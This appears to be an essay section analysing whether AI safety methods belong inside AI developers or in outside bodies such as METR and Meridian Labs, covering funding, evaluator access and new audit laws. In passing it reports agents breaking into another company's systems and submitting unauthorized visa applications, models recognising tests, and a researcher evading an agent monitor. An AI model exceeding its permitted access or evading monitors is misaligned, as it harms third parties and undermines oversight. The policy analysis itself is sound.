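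Anthropic differs from an ordinary company mainly in who controls it. It is a public benefit corporation, and an independent body elects most of its board. After the listing, its seven founders will together direct a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters. Anthropic says it needs this concentrated control to reduce the risks of AI. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's framework does little to explain what may be the founders' most important change, because none of its six functions covers who controls a company.

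Anthropic still competes with OpenAI under these arrangements. The Straits Times reports that Amodei has called for AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities, and that Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Revenue from its products also pays for safety work. Anthropic contributed to each of the other cases by developing Petri, investing in Goodfire and giving METR access to its systems. There is no way to know whether its founders would have done as much for safety had they stayed at OpenAI.

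### Which cases are spin-offs

The table applies Chesbrough's three criteria: a technology from the parent's laboratory, a researcher who left with it, and a new, legally separate company.

| Case | Who developed the method | What moved | Who pays now | Use by AI developers | Spin-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Barnes's team at ARC | The team and its tests | Mostly donors | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have worked with it | Yes, if a nonprofit counts |
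| Goodfire | Researchers at several laboratories | Researchers, including McGrath | Investors and customers | Unclear, though Anthropic invested | Probably, with DeepMind as the parent |
| Petri | Anthropic's Fellows program | The software and responsibility for it | Meridian Labs, from sources Anthropic did not name | Anthropic uses it on every new Claude model | No |
| Anthropic | OpenAI, for language models | The founding team | Customers and investors | It is a developer itself | Probably, but not for a safety method |

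METR meets the criteria most clearly, but its parent, ARC, was also a nonprofit, so the case is not evidence that an AI developer's business model forced a safety method out of the company. Barnes had worked for two AI developers, but that alone doesn't make either of them the parent, because the tests were developed at ARC.

It is hard to identify what technology left DeepMind for Goodfire. Metcalfe needed a patent license from Xerox, but interpretability researchers have published many of their methods, so McGrath could use what he knew without depriving DeepMind of anything. Goodfire counts as a spin-off if knowledge of a published method is enough. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, whose founders knew how OpenAI trained its language models.

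Petri does not meet Chesbrough's criteria because Meridian already existed and Anthropic announced only a transfer of the software. Excluding such transfers made sense for Chesbrough's study of market value, but applying the same rule to safety methods would exclude a tool that at least one large developer and one government use regularly.

A survey of spin-offs would also miss ideas that companies adopt from outside organizations. In September 2023, METR published a description of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. By February 2025, METR could list published safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR says many developers' policies build on the approach it prototyped. Developers could adopt that approach without hiring anyone from METR or buying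 anything from it.

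## Whether safety methods need a different organization

METR's tests, Goodfire's interpretability tools and Petri all found a home outside the large AI developers. But none of these cases includes a record of a developer refusing a safety method because it could not make money from it. Anyone who wants to apply Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's explanation to AI safety therefore has to argue by analogy with Xerox:

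1. An AI developer judges a new method by how it earns money, which is mainly by charging for the use of its models.
2. Some valuable safety methods do little to increase those sales, so the developer passes them over.
3. An organization with different customers, or with donors, could find a way to support these methods.
4. The methods therefore need an organization other than the developer.

### Testing the analogy

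Commercial interests affect how developers handle safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative when assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons favored secrecy, so readers cannot tell from the decision which one mattered more.

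A company can limit what the public learns from a safety method and still use the method. Evidence that a company refused to use one would have to come from inside the company. That evidence would need careful reading, because a developer might turn down a method that works badly, or turn it down because the same researchers could do something more useful.

Many safety methods also fit a developer's business well. In training with human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. The method grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots much more useful, so developers had an obvious reason to adopt it. If a filter like Xerox's exists, it should mostly affect methods that delay a release or protect people who aren't the developer's customers.

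Most published arguments for outside organizations start from the problem of developers testing themselves, not from business models. In an older post, *third party testing*, Anthropic argued that testing by individual firms under their own rules was not enough. It wanted tests that the public would broadly trust and that would apply to every developer of advanced systems, as in medicine or aviation. Anthropic (2026) later proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new audit laws, making the same point: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework."

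The arguments for outside testing are about trust. Even if a developer understood a test perfectly and ran it every day, outsiders would still have reason to doubt the results it chose to publish. These arguments do not depend on the claim, inferred from Xerox, that a developer's business model keeps its managers from seeing the value of a safety method.

Even if developers pass over good methods, a new organization may not be necessary. METR says many developers' safety policies build on an approach it had described publicly. An outside organization will also favor some methods over others, since it has to satisfy its customers or donors.

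### Who would pay

Apple paid for PostScript because the software made its printers more valuable. But a test that prevents someone from using AI to attack a hospital protects patients who have never heard of the tester and whom the tester cannot charge.

Having an outside organization run the test does not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for it. Spread evenly, the combined total of at least $2 billion would be $200 million or more every six months, nearly three times the new commitments METR reported for half of 2026. But half of the money would come from Anthropic, which the evaluators are supposed to assess.

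Cassiman and Ueda's model of project refusal can help separate the question of who pays from the question of where a method belongs. In their model, a company should keep a project if *a*, the saving from its own assets, is larger than *V*, the value of keeping room for other projects. The model counts only gains to the company and the departing scientist. Suppose that the public also gains *p*₁ if the developer runs a safety method and *p*₂ if an outside body does. Using *b* for the effect on the developer's existing business and *u* for the method's value on its own, the total gains are:

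- inside the developer: *a* + *b* + *u* − *V* + *p*₁
- in an outside body: *b* + *u* + *p*₂

The outside body is the better place when *p*₂ − *p*₁ is larger than *a* − *V*, that is, when independence adds more to the public benefit than the developer's advantages would save. A method can therefore be very valuable to the public and still belong inside the developer, if it does about as much good there.

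The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. A method loses 6 on its own and has no effect on the developer's other business. The developer's advantage, *a* − *V*, is 8, and independent results would be worth 12 more to the public than the developer's own, so it is better by 4 for an outside body to run the method. But the developer would gain 2 by running it, while the outside body would lose 6 and need funding to cover the loss. Without donors or a law, the better arrangement may never appear.

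### Access and independence

Metcalfe needed one patent license from Xerox and could then build 3Com without further help from the company. An organization that tests AI models needs the developer's cooperation for every new model, and often needs more from the developer than the model itself.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organization Apollo Research, gives three reasons why examining a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo adds that final testing could not have caught problems like those behind the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's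 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer with an employee's access, but the timing of the incident supports it.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, according to a Reuters report on NDTV's website. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove some details. The highest level adds access like an employee's, and Infobae reports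 that only METR has it so far.

METR's assessment gives some idea of how useful access is. Anthropic had already published an estimate, alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, that its progress had accelerated 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used the same kind of test scores but included unreleased models, and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 1.7, so the additional data changed the estimate less than the difference suggests. METR also saw informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated these as very weak evidence because the employees had answered with little thought and a person can speed up without the company speeding up as much.

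METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite having access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

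The redactions prevent readers from checking much of this, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement only if METR can risk annoying Anthropic. METR takes no payment from developers but needs their permission to do this work. According to the Reuters report, experts have questioned the independence of evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI choose themselves. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot decline its examiner, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

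Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess. This rules out the kind of stake Xerox took in its spin-offs. A developer that owned 30 percent of its auditor would profit from the auditor's growth, but the auditor's reports would lose much of their value.

Finally, a safety organization succeeds only if developers change what they do. 3Com, by contrast, could become worth more than Xerox without selling Xerox any network cards. A safety company could reach a valuation of several billion dollars by helping businesses fix chatbots, yet have no effect on the most dangerous models. A small nonprofit could persuade every large developer to adopt a better test and still have little money.

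### An auditing tool inside a developer and outside one

The six functions of a business model show how much a safety method changes when it moves to a different organization. The table compares an automated auditing tool like Petri in two places.

| Function | Inside a developer | In an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| What the product does | Finds problems that engineers can fix before release | Gives governments, customers and the public results they can believe |
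| Customers and payment | The developer's own teams, paid from its general budget | Developers, governments or donors, through fees, contracts or grants |
| Work and complementary assets | Unreleased models, training records and the engineers who built them | Access agreements, secure computers and staff who understand the newest models |
| Costs and profit | An expense, which the developer may recover through fewer failures and delays | Revenue or grants must cover the cost of the tool and of getting access |
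| Value network and competitors | Supplies the teams that release models and competes with them for computing power | Works between developers and regulators and competes with other auditors |
| Lasting advantage | Knowledge of the developer's own models | A reputation for fairness and a test that many developers use |

Even the same software can serve different purposes inside and outside the company. Inside, it produces a list of things to repair, so a harsh result is useful. An outside body uses it to produce a judgment for other people to rely on, and the developer may not welcome a harsh one. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a more lenient auditor the following year.

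Some invented costs show what the move would buy. Suppose it costs $3 million a year to maintain the tool and $200,000 to carry out each audit, and that five developers each audit five models a year:

| Arrangement | Annual cost of 25 audits |
|---|---|
| Each developer maintains its own tool | $20 million |
| The developers share one tool but run the audits themselves | $8 million |
| An outside body maintains the tool and runs the audits, with $300,000 in access costs for each | $15.5 million |

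Sharing the tool saves $12 million and does not require an outside auditor, because a developer can publish the code itself. Anthropic published Petri's code seven months before giving the tool to Meridian Labs. Paying an outside body to run the audits costs $7.5 million more than sharing the code, but makes the audits independent. Petri now falls between the last two rows, since Meridian maintains it but developers can still run it on their own models.

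Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's framework is useful here because it requires naming the customer. But it assumes that the customer's needs are the ones that matter, and the people who most need an honest audit may not be the ones paying for it.

### Laws and promises that could create customers

In the United States, new laws and voluntary commitments could supply the missing customers, though most had not taken full effect by early December 2026.

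Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a redacted summary of each audit and share the full report with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

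While the bill was before the legislature, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The revenue threshold addresses most of that objection. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already conduct the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

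TechNet's objection is the stronger one, because the auditors have to check whether a developer complies with the safety framework it wrote for itself. An accounting firm can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were good tests, so the law may create more work for accountants than for people with new safety methods. However, the framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to evaluate catastrophic risks, which may bring some work to technical testers.

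The audit market will be small in any case. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn a total of $30 million, less than half of what METR raised in six months. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in that much about every 20 minutes at its October revenue rate. Developers will probably comply more to protect their reputations than to avoid the fine.

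California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for auditors. Newsom then issued an executive order that brings some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside AI companies. Developers still have some reason to buy an audit, since it may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

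AB 1405 would also restrict anyone who tried to repeat the Xerox pattern by leaving a developer with an auditing method. Auditors would not be allowed to evaluate their own earlier work, and an audit firm could not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. These rules would protect independence, but a researcher who left would often have to wait a year before using her method on the systems she knew best.

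A separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These companies could become customers for an auditing tool, but they would want it to find harm to children, not attempts by a model to escape human control.

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of its board. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points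 out. It leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn these steps into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. Jay Clayton, who heads the government task force that met them, said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* that it is also considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Six companies now need auditors within a month, which creates real demand two years before California's registration rule applies. Without a common standard, though, a company could keep its promise by hiring either a demanding technical evaluator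 or a firm that mostly reviews paperwork.

The commitments to embedded evaluators mainly offer access rather than money. METR began working inside Anthropic on these terms in October. McCandlish says METR's study of research speed started well before this arrangement and is separate from it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to provide a second group of evaluators. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may hesitate to embarrass a leading supplier. UA.News' October article *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but it names no evaluator. Either company could withdraw its invitation, so a legal right of access would be worth more to an evaluator than a voluntary agreement.

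### The case for staying inside

When a safety method stays with the developer, the researchers working on it have access to the models, the computing power and the engineers who can act on their findings. They also avoid months of negotiation over trade secrets. Anthropic was including Petri in its assessments of new Claude models well before it gave the tool away, which is good evidence that a developer will use its own safety research when the research helps it assess a product. Human-feedback training spread even further because customers could notice the improvement.

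Adopting a safety method does not guarantee that it works well or that the developer applies it strictly. Anthropic had software to monitor its own agents, but a METR researcher got past it with modest effort. Anthropic had also adopted an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR thought the company might have crossed it without saying so. In both cases, the public learned of the possible failure from an outsider.

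Internal controls have missed other things too. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. The incident shows a gap in the company's controls, but outsiders can't tell how large it is because they don't know how many similar actions the controls prevented.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has let outsiders look more closely than many companies would. Developers also tend to announce the methods they adopt and say nothing about those they drop. Judging adoption from these announcements has the same weakness as studying six spin-offs chosen after their results were known. A better study would list the safety methods a developer's researchers proposed over several years, then find out which the company was still using and why it dropped the others.

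### Where different methods belong

Training methods and software that monitors a developer's agents belong inside the developer, because they have to work on its systems every day and because independence adds little when fixing problems. Outsiders are more useful for occasionally trying to break these protections, as METR did.

Both the developer and an outside organization should test for dangerous capabilities. The developer should run the tests during training, when it can still change the model. But a government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release has good reason to want someone who does not profit from the result to run the same tests. The outside tester will need nearly the same access as an employee, and funding that the developer cannot withdraw.

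Auditing software is easy to copy, so several organizations can use it at once. It makes sense for an outside body to maintain the common version and for developers to use it freely. The outside body should also choose the test situations and run the test when the public will rely on the results.

It is less clear whether interpretability needs a different organization. Researchers anywhere can develop its methods on openly published models, and a company such as Goodfire may find customers for that work. The developers of the most advanced models have the access needed to study them and will probably do most of that research. An outside group would have a stronger claim to that access once it could use interpretability to check a developer's statement that a model is safe.
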